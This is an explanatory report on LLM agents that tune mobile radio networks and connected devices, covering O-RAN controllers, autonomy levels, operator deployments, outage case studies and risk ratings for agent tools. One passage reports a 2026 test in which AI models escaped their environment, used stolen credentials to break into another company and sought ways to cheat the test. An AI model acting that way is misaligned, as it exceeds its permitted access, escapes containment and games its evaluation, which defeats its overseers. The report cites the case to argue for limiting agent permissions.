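# Language-model agents that control radio networks and connected devices: how they fail and how to oversee them

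## Radio networks, connected devices and the agents that control them

A mobile network consists of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones and other devices, and a core network that links the base stations to the internet and the telephone system. Engineers call the base stations, their antennas and their software the radio access network, or RAN. Operators have automated parts of the RAN for decades. More recently, researchers have given some of this work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At least one large operator has done the same since 2025.

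An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads data, calls tools, and uses the results to choose its next step. A tool call is a structured request to run a program, which might look up a traffic figure or change how an antenna transmits. Agents can control thermostats, locks, meters and routers in the same way, because the makers of these devices already manage them remotely through software.

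### One phone and one base station

The base station keeps transmitting reference signals, whose patterns are available to the phone in advance. The phone compares the pattern it receives with the original to work out how strong the signal is and how the path through the air has changed it.

Radio powers cover an enormous range, so engineers write them as logarithms. The ratio of two powers in decibels (dB) is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so 3 dB is roughly a doubling, 10 dB a factor of ten, and 20 dB a factor of a hundred. The unit dBm expresses a single power relative to one milliwatt. A 40-watt transmitter puts out 46 dBm, and a phone may receive −90 dBm, a billionth of a milliwatt. Subtracting one dBm figure from another gives the ratio of the two powers in dB.

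The ratio that matters most is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, SINR: the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else in the channel. It sets a ceiling on how fast data can flow:

r = W log2(1 + SINR)

Here r is the rate in bits per second, W is the width of the channel in hertz, and SINR is a plain ratio, converted from decibels. For example, with a 20 MHz channel, a received signal of −75 dBm, and interference and noise totalling −88 dBm, the SINR is 13 dB, a ratio of about 20, and the ceiling is 20 million × log2(21), or about 88 Mbit/s. If a neighbouring cell turns up its power and the interference and noise rise to −78 dBm, the SINR falls to 3 dB and the ceiling to about 32 Mbit/s, although nothing has changed at the phone's own base station. Real rates are lower because some of the channel carries control messages and the phone shares the rest with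 others.

The phone reports its measurement to the base station as a channel quality indicator (CQI), a code from 0 to 15 for how densely data can be packed before too many blocks arrive damaged. The base station then picks a matching modulation and error-correcting code. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the data that open radio networks produce, cites an analysis in which signal strength, signal quality, SINR, CQI and the chosen coding scheme moved closely together. Anyone checking an agent's diagnosis should therefore treat agreement among these five readings as closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

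The next step is scheduling. The base station divides its channel into resource blocks, narrow slices of frequency that last a millisecond or less. For each time slot, the scheduler decides which phone gets which blocks, based on the CQI, how much data is waiting, and whether earlier blocks arrived. Giving every block to the phone with the best channel would maximise the total data rate but leave phones at the edge of the cell with little or no data. A common compromise is to divide the rate each phone could get now by the rate it has had recently, and serve the phone with the highest result. An operator can also reserve some blocks for a network slice, which is a share of the network with its own performance targets, set aside for one kind of service, such as ambulances or factory robots.

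The antenna then aims the transmission by beamforming. A modern array has many small elements that send the same signal with slightly different timing, so the waves add up in one direction and largely cancel in others. With 64 elements, the signal in the favoured direction can be up to 18 dB stronger than a single element would produce from the same total power. The phone measures several beams and reports the best one, and the base station switches beams as the phone moves.

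While connected to one cell, the phone also measures the signals from neighbouring cells. When a neighbour's signal is stronger than the serving cell's by a set margin for a set time, the phone reports this to the base station. The base station sends the neighbouring cell a request to prepare, then instructs the phone to switch, which is called a handover. Phones near the boundary switch back and forth if the margin is too small, and stay on a weakening signal until the connection drops if it is too large.

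An agent can affect all this without picking individual resource blocks, by changing the settings these mechanisms work under, such as transmit power, antenna tilt, a slice's share and the handover margin. Most of these settings also affect other cells, as the interference example shows.

### Open controllers and their three timescales

Manufacturers traditionally sold a base station as a closed unit with its own control software. The O-RAN Alliance, a body of operators and suppliers, publishes specifications that divide the base station into parts that different companies can make. A radio unit sits at the mast, a distributed unit handles time-critical tasks such as scheduling, and a central unit handles connections and handovers. Two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs) sit above these units. They are software platforms that host control applications, much as a phone hosts apps. According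 to Verizon, the American operator, the appeal is that these applications no longer have to come from the company that built the radio hardware.

| Where the application runs | Time for one control cycle | Application | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC | over 1 second | rApp | long-term optimisation, policies, training of other models |
| Near-real-time RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApp | steering traffic, dividing resources between slices |
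| Distributed or central unit | under 10 milliseconds | dApp | detecting interference, sharing spectrum |

rApps and xApps are part of the O-RAN architecture, while Mayhoub and colleagues describe dApps as an extension that researchers have proposed. The three levels also use different data. An rApp uses historical records, alarms and configuration files, which give it a wide view. An xApp receives summaries of telemetry, the measurements that equipment sends to its controllers, for each phone, cell or slice. A dApp can use raw radio samples, which are too bulky and too private to send elsewhere.

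An rApp sends instructions down to the near-real-time controller as a policy, which limits what the xApps may decide but contains no radio commands. In one system from the survey, which its developers validated on a commercial dataset from Vodafone, an rApp forecasts traffic and decides when an extra carrier (an additional block of spectrum) can be put to sleep to save energy. It then issues a policy that forbids the traffic-steering xApp from sending phones to that carrier. Without the policy, the xApp would fill the carrier while the rApp was trying to empty it.

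### How operators manage connected devices

Most connected devices, from electricity meters to door locks, run a small program that communicates with a management server. Low-power devices often use a standard called Lightweight M2M; home routers commonly use TR-069 or its successor, USP; many smart-home products use Matter. The standards differ in detail, but all of them let a server read values, change settings and trigger actions.

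Suppose the server sets a thermostat's target to 19°C. Many platforms record both the requested state and the state the device last reported. The two can differ for a long time, since a battery-powered sensor, for example, may sleep for hours between contacts. The server can therefore accept a command before anything physical has changed, and software that reads only the requested state will treat the command as completed.

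On/off commands travel the same route, but they take effect immediately, for example by opening a relay or stopping a pump. If the reply to a command is lost, the sender may repeat the command. Repeating "off" does no harm, but a second "toggle" returns the device to its original state.

Firmware, the device's built-in software, is the slowest and riskiest thing to change. The server sends the device either an update package or an address to download it from. Once the device has the package, it checks the maker's digital signature, installs the update, restarts and reports the result. If the power fails during installation, the device may never start again, so well-designed devices keep the old version in a second area of memory and return to it if the update fails.

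### From a measurement to a changed setting

Radio networks used machine learning before LLMs arrived, and much of what companies now sell as "AI" is of this older kind. Mayhoub and colleagues sort O-RAN applications into those that use statistics and fixed rules, those that use machine learning, and those built on agents. One machine-learning rApp uses a neural network to forecast how many resource blocks a cell will need and how many phones will connect, and switches cells on or off accordingly. It has fixed inputs and two possible outputs, so engineers can list everything it could do and test it against past traffic.

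An LLM agent takes instructions in ordinary language, decides which data to fetch, and picks from whatever tools someone has connected to it, rather than from such a short list. The program around the model, often called a harness, makes this possible. According to NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, the harness takes in the operator's intent (a goal stated without the steps to reach it), keeps the memory of the session, and manages calls to tools and simulations. NVIDIA sells such software, but the description also fits the research prototypes. Several prototypes connect the model to the network through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for presenting data sources and executable tools to a model.

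This example of one pass through the loop uses invented tool names, and all its figures are assumed. An engineer types, "Keep the slowest tenth of users in cell A above 5 Mbit/s this evening." The harness puts this request into the model's input, along with standing rules and a description of each tool.

1. The model outputs a call to a tool named read_cell_metrics, for cell A and the last 15 minutes. The harness runs it and adds the answer to the model's input: 94% of resource blocks in use, slowest tenth of users at 2 Mbit/s.
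2. The model asks for the same figures from the neighbours. Cell B has 41% of its blocks in use.
3. The model outputs a different sort of call, set_handover_offset, from A to B, with a value of 2 dB in place of 0.
4. Ordinary software checks that the call has the right form and passes it to the management system, which writes the new value into the base station's configuration.
5. The handover rule now treats cell B as 2 dB stronger than it is. Phones near the boundary cross over earlier. Some of them accept a slightly weaker signal in return for a less crowded cell.
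6. After the next reporting period the model reads the metrics again. Cell A is down to 81% and its slowest tenth gets 5.4 Mbit/s, so the model reports success and stops. Had the figure stayed at 2, it would have tried something else.

The model produced only text in all six steps. The change happened in step 4, when software turned some of that text into a command. A designer who wanted the model only to advise would have a person do that step instead.

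Published prototypes broadly follow this pattern. In a system by Baena and colleagues, described in the survey, a model collects the needs of an application (a low battery, say) and the state of the network, then drafts a compromise between them. A human operator approves it, and the model later checks whether the phone's signal and error rate improved. Another prototype, LLM-xApp, uses GPT-4 to divide resource blocks between slices. Its prompt lists earlier divisions and their scores, sorted by score, and the model proposes the next division. The model improves without retraining, only because this list grows.

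Developers typically use a language model without fine-tuning it on network data. Ten of the twelve agent systems listed by Mayhoub and colleagues do this, with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1. Most of the designs place the LLM in the slower parts of the system, as an rApp or in the management layer, because it answers too slowly for the faster control loops. Some combine it with older methods. In one, an LLM-based rApp uses network-wide data to give strategic guidance, and an xApp trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) turns that guidance into power settings.

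LLM agents also help with work that doesn't involve changing radio settings. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use in investigating incidents, finding root causes, writing configurations and, to a limited extent, repairing faults. It concludes that reliability depends mainly on the permissions, checks and ways to undo changes that are built around the model. If this is right, a buyer learns little about a system's reliability from knowing which model it uses.

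### The six levels of autonomy

Companies usually describe their progress on a scale from TM Forum, an association of telecoms operators and suppliers. The scale borrows its shape from the one for self-driving cars. It divides a job into five activities and records at each level whether people (P), the system (S) or both carry them out. The version in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) runs as follows:

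| Activity | Level 0: manual | Level 1: assisted | Level 2: partial | Level 3: conditional | Level 4: high | Level 5: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the action | P | P/S | S | S | S | S |
| Noticing what is happening | P | P/S | P/S | S | S | S |
| Analysing why | P | P | P/S | P/S | S | S |
| Deciding what to do | P | P | P | P/S | S | S |
| Setting the goal | P | P | P | P | P/S | S |

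The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for oversight, because the system then makes the decision itself. Even so, the blueprint's level 4 target for fault management is to handle at least 90% of the fault types in scope automatically, while keeping manual review for certain repairs. Level 5 is an aspiration. In TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), which introduced the scale, the time to repair a service falls from weeks at level 0 to minutes at level 3 and seconds at level 4, and at level 5 services "never fail".

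The definitions of the levels have also changed. In 2019, level 2 required control based on an AI model, and people did all the analysis. By 2024, fixed rules were enough for control at level 2, and the system shared the analysis with people. Two companies that claim the same level may therefore be using different editions of the definitions.

People also get confused about what the level applies to. Telecoms Tech News (2026) points out that assessors rate one scenario, meaning one kind of task in one part of the network, such as fault management on the radio side. In June 2026, NBN Co, Australia's wholesale broadband network, and the Swedish supplier Ericsson earned a level 4 validation. It covers service assurance for a single service on NBN Co's fixed wireless network, specifically handling a weather condition that bends radio signals. Ericsson says an AI agent there predicts the disturbance,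 finds the cause, and carries out a fix with automatic rollback (a return to the earlier configuration), without human intervention in the standard workflow. It is fair to ask of any such claim what happens outside that workflow.

By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. In its survey, only 21% of respondents placed themselves at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. NVIDIA likewise puts typical network automation between levels 2 and 3. The validations are compatible with these lower ratings because an operator can hold a level 4 certificate for one task and do most others by hand.

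A validation is limited evidence of how well a system works, because TM Forum's method scores a questionnaire about who or what performs each task. A system that makes every decision itself can reach level 4 even if it decides badly. The score also doesn't depend on technique, so a rule-based program and an LLM agent that take over the same tasks get the same score. CCS Insight's *Practical AI-Powered Network Innovations at DTW Ignite 2025* (2025) describes the service, which TM Forum launched that year, as an independent benchmark. Someone other than the operator does decide the result, but TM Forum is the industry's own association.

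### What operators run today

The clearest case of an LLM agent acting on a live radio network is the RAN Guardian Agent, which the German operator Deutsche Telekom launched in November 2025. Deutsche Telekom built it with Google's Gemini 2.5 model and describes several specialised agents that work in three steps. The first agent searches public sources, such as online directories and social media, for upcoming events in Germany, estimates how many people will attend and where, and verifies its findings. A second component assesses whether the antennas near each event can carry the expected traffic, monitors them in real time, and recommends measures if the load gets high. Another agent then carries out those measures, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting a configuration, and records its actions and their results.

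An older forecasting program would struggle with the first step, which requires reading announcements written for people. This step also means that decisions about a radio network start from text that anyone can post online.

Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that in its first month the agent triggered over 100 remedial actions at Christmas markets, and the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to about a minute. The company also reports that during the Carnival season of February 2026 the agent identified around 130 events expected to draw more than 10,000 people each, served by 611 mobile sites. It checked all of them beforehand. Five reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them.

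These are a company's statements about its own product, and they measure activity and speed, not whether the adjustments helped. Testing that would require comparing the adjusted sites with similar sites that the agent left alone, or counting the changes that engineers later reversed. The Carnival figures also show that the agent acted on fewer than one site in a hundred. It made only five adjustments, so the absence of reported mishaps is compatible with a rather high error rate.

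Deutsche Telekom is nonetheless extending RAN Guardian to its Czech and Croatian networks and developing a successor, MINDR. Also built on Gemini, MINDR is meant to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks together. The operator had tested it and planned to deploy it later in 2026, according to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026). In October, Tomás (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes.

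Verizon's programme is larger and of a different kind. In early November 2026, Verizon and Ericsson announced that they would deploy the Ericsson Intelligent Controller, a platform for rApps, across Verizon's network nationwide within the year. One application, which reshapes the coverage of large antenna arrays, had run around the clock in the field without human guidance. The companies credit it with gains of up to 8.9% in downlink throughput and up to 8% in uplink throughput. These are the best results, so the average gains were presumably smaller. Verizon had also written its own rApp, which moves fixed wireless devices from 4G to 5G so that staff don't have to step in when a handover fails. Three more applications, which detect anomalies, explain their causes and correct them, were still awaiting tests and deployment, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov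 2026)* (2026).

The two companies call these rApps "AI-native", a label that covers any sort of machine learning. The rollout is good evidence that a large operator will let software tune its antennas unattended, but it is no evidence that language models can safely do the same. The history of rApps on live networks is also short. Ericsson (2025) reports that the first optimisation of an operator's live network by a third party's rApp took place at AT&T in July 2025.

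Ericsson's agentic rApp service uses language models and lets staff give instructions in ordinary language. Vivo, a Brazilian operator with about 103 million connections, is among those testing it. In TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia praises the service but adds that only a few of the many suppliers who claim to offer rApps have shown successful deployments in production.

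By comparison, there is little independent evidence on agents that take actions. The academic prototypes have published methods, but a prototype that performs well on a test network has not been exposed to the faults and unusual configurations of a national one. The most useful outside finding comes from TeckNexus, a research firm that tracks 50 operators. None of the operators in its sample had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, Telecoms Tech News reports.

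## What changes when a model acts instead of advising

An advisory model's output affects the network only if a person carries it out, while an acting agent changes the network or a device directly through its tool calls. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes an industry that uses agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and aims in the longer term to have agents carry out the actions themselves. Some operators are already trying this, including Verizon, which is piloting agents that run around the clock and can change configurations, reset network elements or open a ticket for a person.

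### The same wrong answer, twice

Suppose the software that counts the phones in cell C crashes at noon and reports zero from then on, although the cell is actually serving 400 phones. A model assigned to save energy reads an hour of zeros and outputs a proposal to switch the cell off.

An advisory model's proposal goes into an engineer's queue. She knows that cell C covers a railway station and is never empty at lunchtime, so she looks for a fault, finds the crashed process and restarts it. The model's mistake takes up ten minutes of her time. She might have approved the proposal on a bad day, so advice can also do harm.

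When the agent can act, the harness runs the call at once, and the 400 phones lose their connection. Most move to neighbouring cells, but 40 in an underpass find no signal. The agent then reads the counters again to check its work. The counter for cell C shows zero phones, which is now correct because the call disconnected them.

The engineer was useful because she knew something that wasn't in the telemetry. A second model reading the same counters would have been a much weaker check. TM Forum's *The AI did not “go rogue”* also distinguishes recommending a configuration from implementing it, and argues that an agent's permissions should reflect how much harm its actions can do and how easily someone can reverse them.

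Speed makes the mistake worse. If a bad software release had stopped the counters in 300 cells, an engineer who spent five minutes on each proposal would review twelve in the first hour, and would probably become suspicious by the third. An agent that acts directly could switch off all 300 cells in minutes, because the same model tends to repeat a mistake when given the same instructions and input. TM Forum concedes that a person can't meaningfully supervise thousands of decisions at this pace. It wants automated controls, with people setting policy and reviewing exceptions.

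Acting also changes the measurements the agent reads next. In the example, switching off the cell made the false reading true and removed the evidence of the mistake. It also made the neighbouring cells busier, and the agent might then respond to that congestion with further changes. If the engineer had rejected the proposal, cell C would have carried traffic all afternoon and shown that the model was wrong.

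If a home temperature sensor gives a false reading, an advisory system would only display wrong advice, while an agent that controls the boiler could run it all night. False input can also come from public information. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian starts from public event announcements. The company says the agent verifies them, but a fake concert announcement that passed this check could draw network capacity away from people who need it.

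Finally, an acting agent needs credentials, meaning an account with permission to change things, and such accounts often allow more than the task requires. TM Forum cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking skills, escaped the test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The incident shows that an agent may use any credential within its reach, including ones that nobody meant it to have. It doesn't indicate how often a network agent would do anything similar, because OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards and the models' task was to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

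Whether a system is advisory therefore depends on the permissions of its account rather than on its prompt. A model that has write access but is told only to recommend is still an acting agent, because it can make changes if it fails to follow that instruction.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula gives the number of wrong changes that reach the network each day:

errors = N × p × (1 − c)

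Here N is the number of changes proposed each day, p is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong changes that a reviewer catches. Assume the model proposes 500 changes a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones. The model then proposes ten wrong changes a day, and one takes effect. Without the reviewer, c is zero and all ten take effect.

Reviewing 500 changes at an assumed three minutes each takes 25 hours, more than three people can work in a full day. If the operator employs one person instead, that person has to work faster and will probably catch fewer errors. If that person catches half the errors, five a day get through.

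The 90% figure also depends on the reviewer having information the model lacks. If the reviewer's screen shows the same stuck counter, the reviewer may catch almost none of the errors it causes.

An average error rate also does not show whether errors happen together. Ten errors a day for a month and 300 errors in a single afternoon are both 2% of the month's 15,000 changes. Engineers can repair ten unrelated mistakes a day, but they may not be able to cope when a shared cause, such as the faulty release, puts 300 cells out of service at once.

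### The case for letting agents act

Supporters of acting agents reply that faults also do harm until a person responds, and that people cause many of the faults. There is evidence for the second claim. Light Reading's *Can AI save accident-prone telcos from themselves?* lists large outages at KDDI in Japan, Optus in Australia and AT&T in the United States, all of which seem to have come from bad data or software configuration. The outages cost KDDI $49 million and Optus $40 million. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T* reports that Telstra, another Australian operator, could have prevented a nationwide mobile outage by heeding a supplier's warning that one network node needed a software upgrade.

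Telstra has since provided one of the better examples of fast repair. According to Red Hat, which supplied the software, a trial in a live telecoms cloud detected an unplanned infrastructure outage and moved critical network applications to healthy equipment within minutes. The AI agent chooses the remedy and automatically triggers a separate program to apply it, with access controls and a record of each action. This is a vendor's account of one trial, and it doesn't give a failure rate. The Finnish operator Elisa makes a bigger claim, crediting AI automation with cutting network incidents by over 80% (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). Like Verizon's label "AI-native" for its rApps, "AI automation" can include much besides LLM agents.

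An operator can get much of the protection against human error without giving an agent write access. Cisco and the operator Swisscom recreated a past outage and had a group of AI agents test the faulty change before anyone applied it. The tests flagged the exact misconfiguration that had caused the outage, and passed once the engineers had corrected it. The agents checked the change but did not make it. C Spire, a regional American operator, has built a system of three task agents and a supervisor agent to help its staff detect and diagnose faults, according to Fierce Network's *C Spire puts AI to work in its network operations center*. That is also close to advisory use.

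An agent needs write access to save the time between diagnosis and repair. Suppose, with assumed figures again, that 40 of the 500 daily changes are repairs, and that each restores service to 100 users half an hour sooner because nobody has to approve it. That saves 2,000 user-hours of disruption a day. The nine additional errors that a reviewer would have caught each disrupt 200 users for an hour, adding 1,800 user-hours. Letting the agent act therefore produces a net gain of 200 user-hours a day.

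A single error that cuts off 100,000 users for five hours would lose 500,000 user-hours of service and cancel nearly seven years of that daily gain. The case for letting an agent act therefore depends more on the largest error its tools permit than on its average error rate.

### How far one change can spread

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a new network element to the company's live mobile network. This was routine work to add functions and capacity, but the element was misconfigured. Three minutes later, AT&T's customers across the United States lost voice and 5G data service.

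The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, investigated the outage and reported in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) that it affected more than 125 million registered devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls, and prevented more than 25,000 calls from reaching the 911 emergency service. Phones that attached to AT&T's towers could not call 911, though those that could attach to another company's network still could.

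One misconfigured element had such a wide effect because of how the rest of the network reacted. Equipment further along lacked a control that would have contained the error, so it passed the error on. The network then entered "protect mode", an automatic response meant to keep a fault from spreading to other systems, and disconnected every device.

AT&T took close to two hours to roll back the change. Restoring full service took at least twelve hours, because all the phones tried to register again at the same time and overwhelmed the systems that admit them to the network. AT&T gave priority to FirstNet, its network for the emergency services, and restored FirstNet's infrastructure by 5:00 a.m. It began telling FirstNet customers about the outage 53 minutes later.

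AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, and nobody did. One employee made the error and another loaded the change, and the company's controls did not ensure that anyone approved it before it was loaded. Laboratory testing also missed the problem. The FCC judged in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), a notice to the whole industry, that established practices would probably have prevented or reduced the outage. These practices, all almost a decade old or older, include trying a change in a laboratory that simulates the real network and its load, testing again after installation, and having a written plan for reversing the change.

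No language model was involved. Supporters of agents can fairly call this a human mistake that an automated check might have caught. Andy Ellis of the investment firm YL Ventures, quoted by SC Media, says that automating the deployment of network hardware safely is difficult, so people are often left to trigger such failures by hand. But an agent with the same write access could load the same configuration, and the network would react in the same way. As one of its remedies, AT&T no longer lets maintenance work go ahead without confirmation that the required reviews have taken place, which would help whether a person or an agent was making the change.

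### Rating every tool

Because the worst error an agent's permissions allow matters so much, anyone who has to approve the agent needs to know what each of its tools can do. Four ratings for each tool cover most of this: scope of effect (how many users, cells or devices one action can harm), reversibility, time to detect harm, and time available to decide.

1. Take the list of tools from the harness's configuration, because design documents go out of date. Treat a general tool, such as one that runs any command, as able to do everything the agent's account allows.
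2. For each tool, find the most harmful call that the software would accept. If a tilt tool accepts a list of cells, rate it for the longest list.
3. Count the users, cells or devices that this call could harm. Include neighbouring cells, shared equipment and automatic reactions such as AT&T's protect mode.
4. Estimate how long users would wait for normal service after someone noticed the mistake. Sending the reverse command is only part of this, as the gap between two hours and twelve at AT&T shows.
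5. Estimate the time to detect harm. This is the interval between reports, multiplied by the number of reports it takes to tell damage from ordinary variation.
6. Ask how long the decision could wait before the delay itself did harm. This is the time available for a person or a slower check.
7. Repeat the exercise whenever a tool, its permitted values or the agent's account changes.

The table applies this to five tools. The ratings are assumptions for an ordinary mobile network whose tools accept one cell, one slice or one device model at a time. An operator would replace them with figures from its own logs and trials.

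| Tool | Scope of effect | Reversibility | Time to detect harm | Time available to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read counters | No direct effect on service; may expose data or overload the management system | Nothing to undo, but nobody can recall leaked data | A wrong reading may go unnoticed until someone acts on it | Seconds to minutes |
| Tilt an antenna | One cell and its neighbours; hundreds to thousands of users | Minutes | Hours to a day, since traffic varies through the day | Hours to days |
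| Change a slice | All users of the slice, plus those who lose capacity to it; possibly many cells | Seconds to minutes for the setting; lost traffic stays lost | Seconds to minutes for the slice; longer for everyone else | Seconds to minutes in a surge; days for planned changes |
| Switch off a cell | The cell's users and its neighbours; may block emergency calls where no other cell reaches | Minutes; a site visit if the cell fails to restart | Minutes if neighbours overload; hours if nobody nearby has a signal | Hours, if the aim is to save energy |
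| Push firmware | Every device of that model, perhaps millions | Minutes if the device kept the old version; otherwise repair or replacement | Minutes to weeks | Days; hours if attackers are exploiting a flaw |

A bad firmware update can affect many devices and be hard to detect and undo, but updates can usually wait, so the delay from requiring human approval does little harm. Switching off a cell to save energy can also wait, but phones left without a signal can't send measurements, so the statistics may look healthy where the harm is worst.

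Changes to a network slice are the hard case because they can have wide effects, and during a surge there is no time to ask anyone. Limiting what the agent can change helps. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Arjun Nanjundappa, an engineer at Samsung, gives the example of an agent that can modify only one slice. A bad decision by that agent would affect only that slice and the users who share its cells.

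Reading counters is rated nearly harmless, which is correct for that tool alone, but the other four tools all act on the readings. A team that rates tools one at a time should also assess likely sequences, such as a wrong reading followed by a switch-off.

Bilal and colleagues propose writing such limits down as "assurance contracts", which define what an agent may observe, propose and execute, and which checks must pass before it acts. Verizon seems to take a similar approach. According to Constellation Research's *Verizon aims for autonomous network*, the company deliberately limits what its agents can do, and requires a security review, a traceable record and the ability to reverse their actions.

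### Outages on record

As of November 2026, no operator or regulator appears to have attributed a telecoms outage to an LLM agent. Several low-quality websites have blamed LLM agents for outages, most prominently the Verizon outage of 14 January 2026.

That outage lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). Verizon apologised that day and promised account credits but gave no cause. Two days later the House Committee on Homeland Security complained in its *Letter to Verizon* (2026) that the company still had not explained the cause sufficiently. On 20 January Verizon called the outage "a software issue", said a full review was under way, and reported no sign of a cyber security problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026).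 The FCC opened an inquiry on 28 January, but in its notice it asks about the effects of the outage and does not name a cause. None of these statements mentions AI.

Roger Entner, an analyst at Recon Analytics, thought a minor software update to the 5G core had probably gone wrong, according to PhoneArena's *The Verizon outage reveals the end of five-nine network reliability*. This is an informed guess that Verizon has not confirmed. "A software issue" could describe many causes. Verizon's agent pilot makes it easier to believe that an AI agent caused this outage, but it is not evidence that one did.

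The claim about Sprint is even weaker. Sprint was already a subsidiary of T-Mobile in June 2020, when The Verge covered an outage on both networks, so it would be strange for Sprint to have had a recent failure as an independent operator. No statement from T-Mobile or a regulator appears to support the story.

| Outage | Cause on record | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| KDDI, July 2022 | Configuration error | KDDI, reported by Light Reading |
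| Optus, November 2023 | Apparently bad data or software configuration | Light Reading |
| AT&T, February 2024 | An employee's misconfiguration, without peer review | FCC |
| Telstra, nationwide mobile outage | Unheeded warning that a node needed a software upgrade | Telstra's managers, reported by TelecomTV |
| Verizon, January 2026 | "A software issue", without details | Verizon, reported by Broadband Breakfast |
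| "Sprint", blamed on AI | None confirmed | No operator or regulator |

Similar stories are likely to follow other outages. When Microsoft, Apple, the American aviation regulator and others had failures within days of each other in November 2026, Nandlall (2026) asked in *Eight outages in six days* whether a coordinated attack or faster software changes might be responsible. In at least one disputed case outside telecoms, press reports linked an outage at Amazon Web Services to the company's coding agent, Kiro.

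The lack of confirmed cases in telecoms is only mildly reassuring. Few agents have write access to live networks, and most of those have had it for a short time. The reporting rules would also not cover most of the mistakes discussed here. American operators file outage reports with the FCC, which presumes them confidential. Under the rules the FCC set out in 2024, operators generally have to report a wireless outage only if it lasts at least 30 minutes and either potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service or threatens a 911 facility. An agent that wrongly switched off a cell with 500 users would have to leave them without service for 30 hours to reach 900,000 user-minutes.

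## Choosing which decisions a language model may make

One of the four ratings for each tool is the time available to decide. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a language model, no matter how good its answers are. Radio conditions can change so fast that an answer that was right when the model started is wrong by the time it finishes.

### A moving car and a slow answer

Suppose an antenna aims a beam 10 degrees wide at a car that passes 50 m away at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s). If the beam is centred on the car at its closest point and then stays fixed, the car leaves the beam once it is 5 degrees off centre. By then it has travelled 50 × tan 5°, or 4.4 m, along the road, which takes about 0.5 s.

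Suppose a language model chooses the beam and needs 3 s to turn the car's position into a direction. The car has moved 25 m by then, so the beam points arctan(25/50), or about 27 degrees, away from it, which is more than five times the beam's half-width. The model could try to aim ahead of the car, but an ordinary tracking program can do the same with much newer data.

The time depends on distance and speed. The same car would stay in the half-beam for about 5 s at 500 m, and a pedestrian for about 3 s at 50 m.

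The fine state of the channel changes much sooner. Radio waves reach the car along several paths, for example off walls and other vehicles, and they reinforce or cancel each other depending on differences of a fraction of a wavelength. Engineers estimate how long one such pattern lasts, the coherence time, as

T ≈ 0.423 × λ / v

where λ is the wavelength and v the speed. At 3.5 GHz the wavelength is 8.6 cm, so T is about 4 ms, in which the car moves less than 4 cm. A delay of 3 s covers nearly 700 of these periods. Textbooks use different constants in this formula, so the result is a rough scale and not an exact deadline.

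### Matching the decision to the controller

The same comparison works for other decisions. It sets an estimate of how long the decision will stay right as conditions change against the whole delay from measurement to effect. That delay includes the age of the data, every call to the model, any queue, and the time the network needs to carry out the change. It should be much shorter than the time the decision stays right, and a factor of ten is a reasonable starting assumption. The comparison should use the delay of the slowest few per cent of answers, since an average hides them.

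In this table, the 4 ms and 0.5 s come from the car example and the other times are assumptions.

| Decision | How long conditions last | Suitable controller |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for each antenna element | About 4 ms | Signal processing in the base station |
| Coding scheme for the next block | Milliseconds | Scheduler or a small trained network |
| Beam for the car | About 0.5 s | Beam-tracking program |
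| A slice's share as traffic varies | Seconds to a minute | xApp, perhaps with a small language model |
| Priorities and minimum shares | Hours, or until the operator's goals change | LLM, with checks on its output |

This leads to a layered design in which a language model sets goals and limits, an xApp or smaller model applies them, and numerical software controls beams and schedules. If an operator asks for ambulances to get at least 10 Mbit/s, the language model might take 3 s to turn that into a policy, but the beams keep following the ambulances in the meantime.

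Machine learning can still be used in the fastest layer. *LOLLA* (2026) describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning that picks the coding scheme within each radio slot's time budget. Deadlines differ even within this layer. According to *Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN* (2026), a program that detects interference is still useful if its result arrives 2 ms late, while a neural receiver has to finish within the slot.

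### A language model for each layer

*Toward Autonomous O-RAN* (Navidan, Cheraghinia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of model for each O-RAN control loop. An LLM runs as an rApp, turns the operator's goals into policies, and decides when other models need retraining. Small language models run as xApps, divide resources between slices, and can switch older xApps on or off. Next to the radio, dApps run a neural network pre-trained on raw radio samples, which processes signals rather than text. If a dApp's output arrives too late, the base station discards it and uses the conventional scheduler.

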